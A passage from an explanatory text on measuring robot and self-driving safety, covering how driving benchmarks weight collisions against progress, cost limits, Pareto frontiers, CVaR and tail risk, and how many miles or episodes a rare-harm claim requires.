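The gates prevent good driving from offsetting a collision only within a single scenario. nuPlan averages the scores over all scenarios, so good driving in some can still offset collisions in others. A planner that hits someone in 5 of 100 scenarios, scoring 0 in those and 0.95 in the rest, averages 0.9025. It ranks above a planner that never hits anyone and scores 0.90 in every scenario.

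Within a scenario, the weights favour caution. A car that makes exactly a fifth of the human's progress but is otherwise perfect scores 0.75. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures reward conservative driving, and they describe the scoring scheme as an initial, hand-tuned proposal. The score also has the problem with fault described earlier, since it does not penalise a planner when another vehicle hits it from behind.

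Developers adapt to such weights. *CaRL* (2025) trained a version of its planner with a reward that matched nuPlan's 5:5:4:2 ratio, to maximise its score. This is legitimate, but a high score then partly reflects how closely the developers copied the benchmark's preferences. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports two other figures beside the combined score. One is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, which shows how often a planner avoided a disqualifying failure. The other is a pass rate that requires good results on all the core measures at once.

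#### NAVSIM and the human driver's mistakes

NAVSIM applies the same idea to a single four-second plan. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. *FlowR2A* (2026) gives the formulas for both versions of the score:

**Version 1 = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12**

**Version 2 = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16**

The gates are avoiding at-fault collisions (NC), staying in the drivable area (DAC), driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). The weighted measures are progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and comfort (C, later split into HC and EC).

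Planners with the same total score can drive very differently. In results compiled in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026), PDM-Closed and AutoVLA both score 89.1 on version 1. PDM-Closed scores 94.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions and AutoVLA scores 98.4, so PDM-Closed loses more than three times as many points on that measure. It makes up for them with a progress score of 99.9, compared with 81.9 for AutoVLA.

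Changing the benchmark version can also change which behaviour scores higher. When Kirby and colleagues trained their planner, DrivoR, to aim for points further ahead, its validation score rose from 90.0 to 90.6 on version 1 but fell from 39.4 to 37.8 on a version 2 test that starts the car from disturbed positions.

Version 2 also cancels a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same situation. *CLOVER* (2026) describes the purpose as reducing false positives. For example, a human may cross into the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry, and it would be odd to penalise a planner for doing the same. But humans also break rules by mistake, so if the driver ran a red light out of inattention, the planner may run it without penalty.

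Totals that use this filter may not be comparable. *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a version 2 score of 90.9 for its planner and 90.3 for the human driver. The planner's reported total is higher despite a worse collision score (99.0 against 100), helped by greater progress (90.8 against 87.4). But the human's published sub-scores would give about 94 under the formula, so the two totals may come from different versions of the software. For this reason, *DriveFuture* (2026) separately reports scores from before and after a correction to the human filter. On version 1, where the human's sub-scores match the total, the human leads by 94.8 to 93.8.

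### Does progress count for more than avoiding collisions?

Two combined scores can rank planners differently, even when both include safety. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight planners scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives a whole route and other vehicles react to it. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between each NAVSIM measure and Bench2Drive's driving score, where 1 means both put the planners in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

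| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive score |
|---|---:|
| Combined score, version 1 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results of the eight planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It ranked third on NAVSIM's combined score but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues conclude that SafeDrive was too cautious and that Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving lowered its score.

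Their own data offer little support for this explanation. The two planners that overtook SafeDrive in the rankings, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, made less progress on NAVSIM than it did (82.3 and 81.8, compared with 84.3). The researchers also say they used Bench2Drive's own scoring protocol, which leaves slow driving out of the driving score and reports it separately. SafeDrive may still have got stuck or run out of time, but they do not report how its routes failed.

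Eight planners are too few to show that the correlations for progress and collisions differ. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. Leaving out SafeDrive alone raises the collision correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67. The planners' collision scores also span only 1.7 points, compared with 12.6 for progress, which makes a correlation with collisions harder to detect. Wang and colleagues add that Bench2Drive scores can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model.

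Even a firm correlation between progress and Bench2Drive's driving score would not show that progress matters more than safety, because the score itself favors progress. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route keeps 60 points, so a car that stops safely partway must complete more than 60% of the route to beat it. If the researchers had compared NAVSIM's measures with collisions per route instead, avoiding collisions might have been the better predictor.

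SafeDrive also finished a smaller share of routes without any infraction (42.4%) than its two rivals (50.0% and 50.5%). A heavier penalty for collisions might therefore not restore its rank, but that share does not distinguish a car that waited too long from one that crashed. The study does not show whether SafeDrive drove too timidly, drove badly in the simulator, or ranked lower because the score undervalues safety. Publishing each planner's collisions and timeouts would mostly settle this.

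### Counting only safe successes

A benchmark can count only the episodes that reach the goal without a violation, so it doesn't have to decide how much to penalize a collision. Bench2Drive does this with its success rate, which it publishes beside the driving score. An episode with a collision counts as a failure no matter how much progress the car made.

Driving score and success rate sometimes rank planners differently. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, SparseDriveV2 leads DiffRefiner on driving score (89.2 to 87.1) but trails it on success rate (70.0% to 71.4%). Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their planner led Think2Drive on driving score (92.4 to 91.9) but trailed it on success rate (83.8% to 85.4%), although both gaps are within the variation between their training runs.

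Safe success is a good measure of how often a robot does its job properly, but it has a serious flaw as a ranking rule because every other outcome counts as zero. A car that stops in a lay-by scores the same as one that hits a pedestrian or one that finishes after rolling slowly past a stop sign. Although the rule has no explicit weights, it treats a crash and a harmless failure as equally bad. Suppose one robot has 80 safe successes and 20 crashes in 100 attempts, while another has 78 safe successes and gives up harmlessly in the other 22. The first robot ranks higher, despite its crashes.

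Safety-adjusted success, described earlier for robot arms, has the same gap.

### Setting a limit on cost

Another approach keeps capability and safety apart and sets a limit on the harm. Researchers who train robots by trial and error usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, in which the robot repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a separate cost for undesirable events:

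**Maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d**

The limit d is the largest average cost per episode that the designers will accept. OpenAI built Safety Gym, released in 2019, around such a limit. Its simulated robots drive to targets, press buttons or push boxes among hazards and fragile objects. The benchmark records reward and cost separately. Each time step in a hazardous zone, for example, can add a cost of 1. In the main experiments, the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Any policy that exceeds the limit ranks below every policy that stays within it, regardless of reward.

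The invented policies below show how the ranking depends on the limit.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| P | 24 | 60 |
| Q | 18 | 26 |
| R | 17 | 24 |
| S | 15 | 5 |

With a limit of 25, R wins and Q fails by one point. S gets no credit for causing about a fifth as much cost as R. With a limit of 10, S wins, and with a limit of 100, P wins. The designers no longer have to decide how much reward a collision is worth, but they must decide how much cost is acceptable. Many engineers will find that easier, because safety standards and regulators often set limits but rarely specify how much performance would justify a given harm.

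Training under such a limit does produce an exchange rate. A common method maximises

**Reward − λ × (cost − d)**

and adjusts λ as training goes on. When the cost is above the limit, λ rises and violations become more expensive. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. At the end, λ approximates how much reward the robot could gain if the designers relaxed the limit by one unit. The computer finds the price that fits the limit, so nobody has to guess it beforehand. In OpenAI's experiments, methods of this kind kept closer to the limit than constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate algorithm.

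Safety-Gymnasium, which researchers at Peking University released in 2023, extends the approach to robots that rely on camera images and to groups of robots. It also keeps reward and cost separate.

A limit on the average cost can still allow very dangerous episodes. An average of 25 could mean 25 bad steps in every episode, or 39 clean episodes and one that spends all 1,000 steps in danger. Limits on the worst episodes, which the next section discusses, are one way to prevent this. The result can also be unreliable if the test is short, because a second trial could easily reverse which of Q and R passes and which fails.

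### Plotting the frontier

Evaluators can show the available trade-offs instead of choosing a limit or a penalty weight. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier. Someone who cares only about the plotted measures has no reason to choose a policy off the frontier.

In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, an onboard system alerts pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close. A system that alerts more readily prevents more collisions, but needless alerts disrupt air traffic and may lead pilots to ignore them. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed the existing system, TCAS. Its designers assign a penalty to a near mid-air collision and a much smaller one to an alert, and a computer calculates the best advice for each situation.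 They repeat the calculation with different alert penalties to produce a series of systems, then test each one in simulated encounters and plot collision risk against alert rate.

The invented figures below show what such a plot can reveal.

| System | Alerts per 1,000 encounters | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existing system | 60 | 80 |
| New system, few alerts | 10 | 100 |
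| New system, medium | 50 | 70 |
| New system, many alerts | 100 | 10 |

The medium setting beats the existing system on both measures, so the designers can call it an improvement without deciding how many extra alerts they would accept to prevent one collision. Choosing among the three new settings does require that judgement, but the people choosing can see what they would gain and lose.

A weighted sum would never select the medium setting. If the weight on an alert is less than 1.2 times the weight on a collision in these units, the setting with many alerts has a lower total than the medium one. If it is more than 0.75 times, the setting with few alerts has a lower total than the medium one. Every possible weight meets at least one of these conditions. The medium setting may still be the best choice for an airline that can tolerate at most 50 alerts.

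The same method distinguishes planners with equal combined scores. The table uses the NAVSIM version 1 results published by Kirby and colleagues.

| Driver | Collision score | Progress | Combined score | On the frontier? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Human driver | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 | yes |
| DrivoR, largest training set | 99.1 | 91.6 | 94.6 | yes |
| Centaur | 99.5 | 85.9 | 92.6 | no |
| AutoVLA | 98.4 | 81.9 | 89.1 | no |
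| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.9 | 89.1 | yes |

AutoVLA and PDM-Closed tie on the combined score, but three other drivers beat AutoVLA on both collisions and progress. PDM-Closed makes the most progress, but it also has by far the worst collision score, so its progress doesn't make it a good choice. It also has an unfair advantage because it receives the exact positions of other road users instead of having to find them in camera images.

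A frontier is more informative when developers test each policy at several settings. DrivoR predicts separate safety, comfort and progress scores for each path it considers, then combines them to choose one. Changing how much each score counts makes it more or less cautious without retraining. Kirby and colleagues tried a single setting that was more cautious, which improved safety and comfort but reduced progress. Testing a series of such settings would show whether another planner is safer than DrivoR at the same level of progress.

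A frontier doesn't identify a single winner. With many measures, most policies are best at something, so few are eliminated. Measurement error also makes the frontier's position uncertain, and a policy can land on it through a lucky test.

### The case for a single score

People who defend a single score can point out that somebody has to decide. A company can install only one version of its software, and most training methods need one number to improve. A leaderboard with ten columns lets each team advertise the column in which it leads. A reader who skims the ten columns also trades capability against safety, but nobody can inspect how. A published formula at least makes that trade-off explicit, so others can criticise it, as Zimmerlin and colleagues did with CARLA's.

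These are good reasons to publish a combined score, but not to publish it alone. Readers need the separate measures to calculate a score with other weights, and they can't recover those measures from a total of 89.1. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend displaying the measures separately. A buyer can also choose a policy without deciding how much capability would offset a given amount of harm, by ruling out every policy above a harm limit and then choosing the most capable of the rest.

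Relying on one number is also risky because it can be gamed. An earlier CARLA formula gave higher scores to cars that stopped early, but anyone who checked route completion could see the problem immediately, because a car that covers 11.5% of its route is plainly not driving well.

If a benchmark ranks policies by a combined score, its designers can show how much the order depends on their weights. In the example at the start, Car A leads Car B by 95.9 to 95.0 because CARLA's coefficient for hitting a vehicle is 0.70. At a coefficient of 1.0 the cars tie, and above that Car B wins. A reader who thinks hitting a vehicle is at least as bad as leaving half a route undriven then knows not to rely on Car A's lead.

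## Why do averages hide rare, severe harm?

Suppose two robots each complete 1,000 episodes, and an evaluator gives every episode a loss, a number for the harm caused. Robot A has a light bump, with a loss of 1, in 100 episodes. Robot B has a single accident with a loss of 100. Their average loss is the same, but an evaluator could rank either robot as safer by summarizing the same losses in a different way.

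| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |

Robot B looks harmless when measured by value at risk, but more dangerous than Robot A when measured by the mean harm in the worst episodes. The gap widens as that mean is taken over a smaller share of episodes.

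The average accounts for severity, since it counts Robot B's accident as heavily as all of Robot A's bumps together. A company that insures thousands of such robots could reasonably see no difference between them. But *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames, 2020) argues that safety on average is a reasonable goal only for someone who cares about the outcome of many runs. A person whom Robot B injures experiences only one run. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) asks whether passengers would be happy to ride in a driverless car if told that its average behaviour is not to crash.

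### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) at level p is the smallest loss that covers at least a share p of episodes:

**VaR_p(L) = the smallest z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ p**

Value at risk (VaR) at 95% is the smallest loss that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed. For Robot A it is 1, because only 90% of episodes have a loss of 0. For Robot B it is 0, because 99.9% of episodes have a loss of 0, and it would still be 0 if the accident had a loss of a million.

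Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share α of episodes:

**CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, for u from 1 − α to 1**

For recorded episodes that all count equally, this is simply the mean of the worst ones. An equivalent formula is easier to optimise:

**CVaR_α(L) = minimum over z of [z + average of max(L − z, 0) / α]**

With α = 5%, the minimum for Robot B is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, at z = 0. The minimum for Robot A is 1, at z = 1.

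*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit et al., 2024) also describes CVaR more intuitively, as the average of all losses at or above VaR. This shortcut fails when many episodes have the same loss. Robot B's VaR is 0 and every episode has a loss of at least 0, so the shortcut gives the plain average of 0.1 instead of the correct CVaR of 2. This problem will often occur in safety logs where most episodes are harmless.

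Some robotics papers use the opposite sign, measuring something that is safer when it is larger. *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023), for example, uses a drone's distance from a wall. With this sign, the dangerous tail is at the low end and CVaR lies below VaR, as in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025). Suppose a drone keeps 30 centimetres more than the required distance on 95 flights and 10 centimetres less on the other five. Its average margin is 28 centimetres, but its CVaR for the worst 5% of flights is −10 centimetres.

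The meaning of α also varies between papers. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) averages over the worst 1 − α of episodes, so its CVaR at 0.95 is what others call CVaR at 0.05. Stating the share in words ("the worst 5%") prevents confusion.

### The coherence axioms

Researchers in finance proposed four conditions, called the coherence axioms, that a sensible risk measure should meet. To apply them to robots, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a certification agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the losses the robot may cause. The risk ρ is the size of the deposit.

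| Axiom | Formula | What it means for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if L ≤ L′ in every outcome, ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′) | A car that costs less in both sun and rain never needs a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | A certain extra cost of $50 adds $50 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bL) = b × ρ(L), for b ≥ 0 | Switching to another currency only converts the amount |
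| Subadditivity | ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′) | Two robots together never need more than their two separate deposits |

CVaR satisfies all four properties, but VaR violates subadditivity. Suppose each of two robots has an independent 4% chance per day of an accident that causes a loss of 100. Each robot's VaR at the 95% level is 0, because 96% of its days are free of accidents. The chance that at least one of them has an accident is 7.84%, so their combined VaR is 100, which is more than the sum of their separate VaRs. With CVaR for the worst 5%, each robot's value is 80 and the pair's is about 103, which is less than the sum of 160.

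This matters for benchmarks because evaluators choose how long an episode lasts. If a robot has a 1% chance of an accident in each hour, every one-hour episode has a VaR of 0 at the 95% level. A ten-hour shift has a 9.6% chance of an accident, so its VaR is not 0. An evaluator could therefore report a VaR of 0 by splitting the shift into one-hour episodes. The hourly CVaRs, by contrast, always add up to at least the CVaR of the whole shift.

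Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms. Robots whose losses always rise and fall together should get no discount on their combined deposit, and two robots with the same distribution of losses should need the same deposit. They also show that a robot using a measure that breaks the axioms can choose the worse of two controllers. Suppose one controller's losses are 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another's are 2, 2, 3 and 4 under the same disturbances. The first is never worse, but a robot that minimises the mean plus the variance, a popular measure, would choose the second, because it scores 3.44 and the first scores 3.75.

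In their example for VaR, one controller produces a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other produces a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. VaR at the 70% level is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR would choose the second despite its 20% chance of losing ten billion. This happens because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its cut-off, which is a separate fault from breaking subadditivity.

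These arguments are convincing against VaR and mean plus variance, but they don't show that CVaR is better than the average, because the average and the worst case both satisfy all six axioms. To prefer CVaR, we must also judge that severe outcomes deserve extra weight. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that subadditivity suits every robot. For example, a humanoid's controller may add together penalties for tilting the torso and for looking away from a target, but the robot can't do the two things separately, so it is unclear what their separate risks would mean.

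### Where benchmarks average

Benchmarks average at several levels, and rare harm can disappear at any of them. The lowest level is the time steps within an episode. Safety-adjusted success, the ForesightSafety-VLA score described earlier, divides an episode's cumulative cost by its length. In a 300-step episode, a single step with a cost of 30 gives the same average as a cost of 0.1 at every step. If the robot then stood still for another 300 steps, the average would halve.

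The Violation Severity Index of Fan and colleagues uses the worst moment of each episode, which avoids averaging over time, but it still averages over episodes. An index of 0.1 could mean that every episode had a violation of depth 0.1, or that one episode in ten reached the maximum depth of 1 and the rest were safe. Dividing the index by the share of unsafe episodes distinguishes these cases by giving the average depth among unsafe episodes. On the tabletop tasks, the policy VLA-Adapter had an index of 0.104 and was unsafe in 18.0% of episodes, so its unsafe episodes had an average depth of 0.58. OpenVLA-7B had an index of 0.174 and was unsafe in 22.6% of episodes, so the average depth was 0.77.

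Averages over tasks can hide a task that always goes wrong. Each of Fan and colleagues' tabletop suites has ten tasks with 20 episodes per task. Suppose one policy commits a violation in two episodes of every task, while another commits one in all 20 episodes of a single task and none elsewhere. Both have a violation rate of 10%, but nobody should use the second policy for that task. CVaR over the pooled episodes doesn't distinguish them either. If every violation has a loss of 1, the mean of the worst 5% is 1 for both policies. The more tasks a benchmark has, the less each one affects the average. Among the 18 kitchen tasks, a task that always goes wrong adds only 5.6 percentage points to the average violation rate.

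Averaging across types of scenario has the same effect. If a pedestrian steps into the road in 10 of 1,000 simulated drives and the car hits the pedestrian in 5 of them, the collision rate is 0.5% overall but 50% in the drives where a pedestrian steps into the road.

Even CVaR can hide an unsafe policy if evaluators train a policy several times and publish only the mean result. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a simulated walking robot five times with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 10.7 across the five policies, but for one policy it was 28.3, which is above the limit. They therefore call a method safe only if every trained policy stays within the limit.

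### Limiting the tail during training

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) compared limiting average cost with limiting CVaR for a simulated robot that learns to drive to a goal past a hazardous area. Each step in the area costs 1, and the limit is 15 per episode. SAC-Lagrangian, an algorithm of the kind described earlier that adjusts the penalty for violations, limits the average cost. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) limits CVaR over a chosen share of the worst episodes. The researchers trained each method three times and ran 300 test episodes.

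| What the method limits | Average cost | Mean cost of worst 10% | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Average cost (SAC-Lagrangian) | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst 90% (WCSAC) | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst 50% (WCSAC) | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst 10% (WCSAC) | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its cost limit, but 30 of the 300 episodes produced about 99% of the total cost. Its worst episodes were also much worse than those of the robot with no limit. Limiting the cost of the worst 10% of episodes reduced that cost to 14.3, but also produced the lowest reward in the table.

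The choice between average and tail does not explain the whole difference. The worst 90% of episodes are nearly all of them, so limiting their cost should have almost the same effect as limiting the average. Yet the WCSAC version with the 90% limit cut the average cost from 14.3 to 4.2 and earned more reward. Something else about the method, or luck over three training runs, must have contributed. Comparing the three WCSAC versions with each other is fairer, and among them, applying the limit to a smaller share of the worst episodes led to lower tail costs and lower reward.

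WCSAC also approximates the distribution of future costs as a bell curve, so it calculates CVaR for the worst 10% as the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. This can badly underestimate the cost of rare accidents. For Robot B, the same method would put the mean of the worst 0.1% at about 11 instead of 100.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler test in which the right answer is known. A robot can reach its goal by a long path that always costs 4, or by a short path that usually costs 2 but costs 20 when a guard is present. The limit is 5. With a 10% chance of a guard, the short path costs 3.8 on average, less than the long path. SAC-Lagrangian took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC, which had to keep the worst 5% of outcomes within the limit, learned to take the long path in only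 three runs. Caution can stop a robot from exploring enough to find any path to the goal. A new method, ORAC, encourages the robot to explore actions whose effects are uncertain, and it found the long path in eight runs.

The more recent *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also adjusts the penalty for violations according to CVaR, and reports the lowest cost in 7 of 10 tasks. But Tetteh and Fleming point out that the main results give only average costs, which don't show how much the tail improved.

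Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost on three navigation tasks, with a limit of 25. The mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task met the limit even on average. The table shows that combination and some results from further tests, including those of OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC. Rewards are not comparable between tasks.

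| Task | Method | Reward | Average cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving to goals (PointGoal1) | Constrained policy optimisation | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Pushing a box (PointPush1) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| Running under a speed limit (HalfCheetah) | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Running under a speed limit (HalfCheetah) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

In the box-pushing task, practically all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. (Tetteh and Fleming give the ratio of tail to average as 10.2. It cannot exceed 10 when costs are never negative, so the excess is presumably due to rounding.)

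In three of four running and walking tasks, every policy trained with OQ-SAC kept the tail within the limit. In the fourth, which used the walking robot described earlier, one policy in five exceeded it. OQ-SAC did not control the tail in any of the four navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a robot can control the tail only if it can often finish an episode both safely and with a high reward. On one navigation task, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe. With stricter limits on PointGoal1, the reward collapsed and the mean cost of the worst 10% still stayed above about 130.

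McCarthy and colleagues were more successful on a modified version of PointGoal1. ORAC cut the mean cost of the worst quarter of episodes from 31.0 to 10.0, exactly the limit, and reduced the reward by only 7%. Their episodes had 400 steps instead of 1,000, and they trained for five million steps, compared with one million in most of Tetteh and Fleming's main tests. A limit on the worst quarter is also looser than one on the worst tenth. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, so it is too early to say that dense hazards make the tail uncontrollable.

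Developers can also control the tail with a strict enough limit on the average. When losses are never negative,

**CVaR_α ≤ average loss / α**

so an average cost of at most 2.5 guarantees that the worst 10% average at most 25. This fits another of Tetteh and Fleming's results, in which ordinary algorithms with stricter limits on average cost also produced safe tails in running tasks, although they trained each policy only once. How a developer trained a policy is therefore poor evidence about its tail, and evaluators have to measure it.

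### Objections to CVaR

CVaR requires numerical losses, and the numbers chosen can change how the robots rank. If the evaluator had given Robot B's accident a loss of 10 instead of 100, the mean of its worst 5% would be 0.2, well below Robot A's 1. VaR only requires ranking outcomes from mild to severe. The average depends on the scale as much as CVaR does, so this problem is no reason to prefer the average. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, which is more suitable for equipment damage than for injuries.

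Deciding how large a share of episodes to count as the worst also takes judgement. Robots A and B have the same CVaR for the worst 10%, the share that Tetteh and Fleming use, and for every larger share. Publishing CVaR for several shares largely solves this problem. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that any measure satisfying all six of their axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs for different shares. A single figure can therefore cover several shares, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

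CVaR still averages the losses within the tail. Suppose Robot C has ten accidents in 1,000 episodes, each with a loss of 10. It has the same CVaR as Robot B for the worst 5% and the worst 1%, although Robot B's one accident is ten times as severe. Only CVaR for a smaller share of episodes, or the single worst loss, distinguishes them. But estimates for smaller shares rest on fewer episodes, and a robot that minimises only its worst possible loss may not move at all. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a car that "would never leave the garage" because its goal is never to crash.

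A less familiar problem is that a robot can pass a CVaR limit on every type of route and still fail it overall. Suppose there are two equally common types of route. On one, the loss is 24, 0 or 0 with equal probability, and on the other it is always 12. The worst two-thirds of episodes average 12 on each type, so the robot passes a limit of 12 on both. When the evaluator pools the routes, the robot fails because the worst two-thirds average 15. They now include every episode with a loss of 24 or 12 and none with a loss of 0. Majumdar and Pavone describe the equivalent problem for a robot that plans ahead. It may reject a plan as too risky even though the plan would look acceptable at the next step, whatever happened in between.

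### Curves and worst groups

An exceedance curve avoids the choice of share. For each level of loss, it gives the share of episodes with a larger one.

| Loss greater than | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |

When losses are never negative, the area under the curve equals the average loss. That area is 0.1 for all three robots (10% × 1, 0.1% × 100 and 1% × 10), but the curves have different shapes. If losses aren't numerical, an evaluator can put categories such as "any injury", "hospital treatment" and "death" along the axis and plot the share of episodes at least that bad. The shares need a logarithmic scale, because Robot B's 0.1% would be invisible on a linear one.

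How often a policy exceeds a limit doesn't show how far it exceeds it. In a small example from Yang and colleagues, a policy with an average cost of 1.8 exceeds its limit of 1.95 in 81% of episodes, but its cost is never more than 2.

A quantile plot contains the same information with the axes swapped, so it shows VaR at every level. It makes the typical episode easy to read but often leaves out the extremes. Yang and colleagues use box plots whose whiskers stop at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which would put both of Robot B's whiskers at zero. They also crop the cost axis to make the limit easier to see, which cuts off data for SAC-Lagrangian, the method with the worst tail.

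Neither plot shows where the harm happened, so evaluators also need results for each group of episodes, such as a task or a type of scenario, especially the worst group. The two policies with a 10% violation rate have identical exceedance curves if every violation has a loss of 1, but their worst tasks have violation rates of 10% and 100%.

Which group looks worst depends partly on luck. If a policy has a true violation rate of 10% on all ten tasks and attempts each 20 times, there is about a 76% chance that at least one task will show a rate of 20% or more. Evaluators can check by running the worst task again with new episodes. The rate will usually move back towards 10% if it was high by chance, but will stay high if the policy consistently fails on that task.

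## How much testing does a claim about rare harm need?

Suppose a robot injures someone in one of every 200 episodes on average. An evaluator who runs 200 episodes has a 37% chance of seeing no injuries. A test without injuries therefore rules out high rates of harm but not low ones, and ruling out lower rates takes more episodes.

### The rule of three

If the chance of harm in each episode is p and the episodes are independent, the chance that n episodes all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

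**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

**p ≈ 3 / n**

After 200 episodes without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one injury in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate could be 0.1% or zero and the test would probably look the same, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

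The handover robot in the first section struck someone's head once in a million handovers. Its maker would need three million handovers without a head strike to show that the rate is no higher than that. One robot doing 10,000 handovers a year would take 300 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take just under four months.

A small test with no failures can rule out only high failure rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software through ten staged encounters on a test track, with a dummy car or a dummy child crossing its path. The Tesla passed all ten, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 26% in encounters like these. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30%, because it runs slightly high for small n.) Liu and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration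 that the method works on a real car, not as a full assessment.

### Miles needed for claims about driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

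That requirement assumes no deaths. If one death occurs along the way, it rises to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths, to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed for two claims that are more demanding.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No worse than this rate, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
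| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the number of events. With x events, the relative error is about 1.96/√x, so an error of 20% requires 96 deaths. The third row assumes that the car really is 20% better and that the test should have an 80% chance of showing it. For a car that is better by a fraction A, the distance is proportional to

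**(1 − A) / A²**

Proving that a car is 50% better therefore takes about a tenth of that distance, while proving that it is 5% better takes 19 times that distance, or 215 billion miles.

These figures treat the rate for human drivers as known and fixed, but Kalra and Paddock point out that it is uncertain and changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for this would increase the required distances further. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before sale. Commercial fleets have since driven far more than test fleets could (a later section examines Waymo's record), but they provide evidence only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Because crashes are more common than deaths, evidence about crashes also accumulates sooner, and a car that has fewer crashes doesn't necessarily cause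 fewer deaths.

### Intervals when harm does occur

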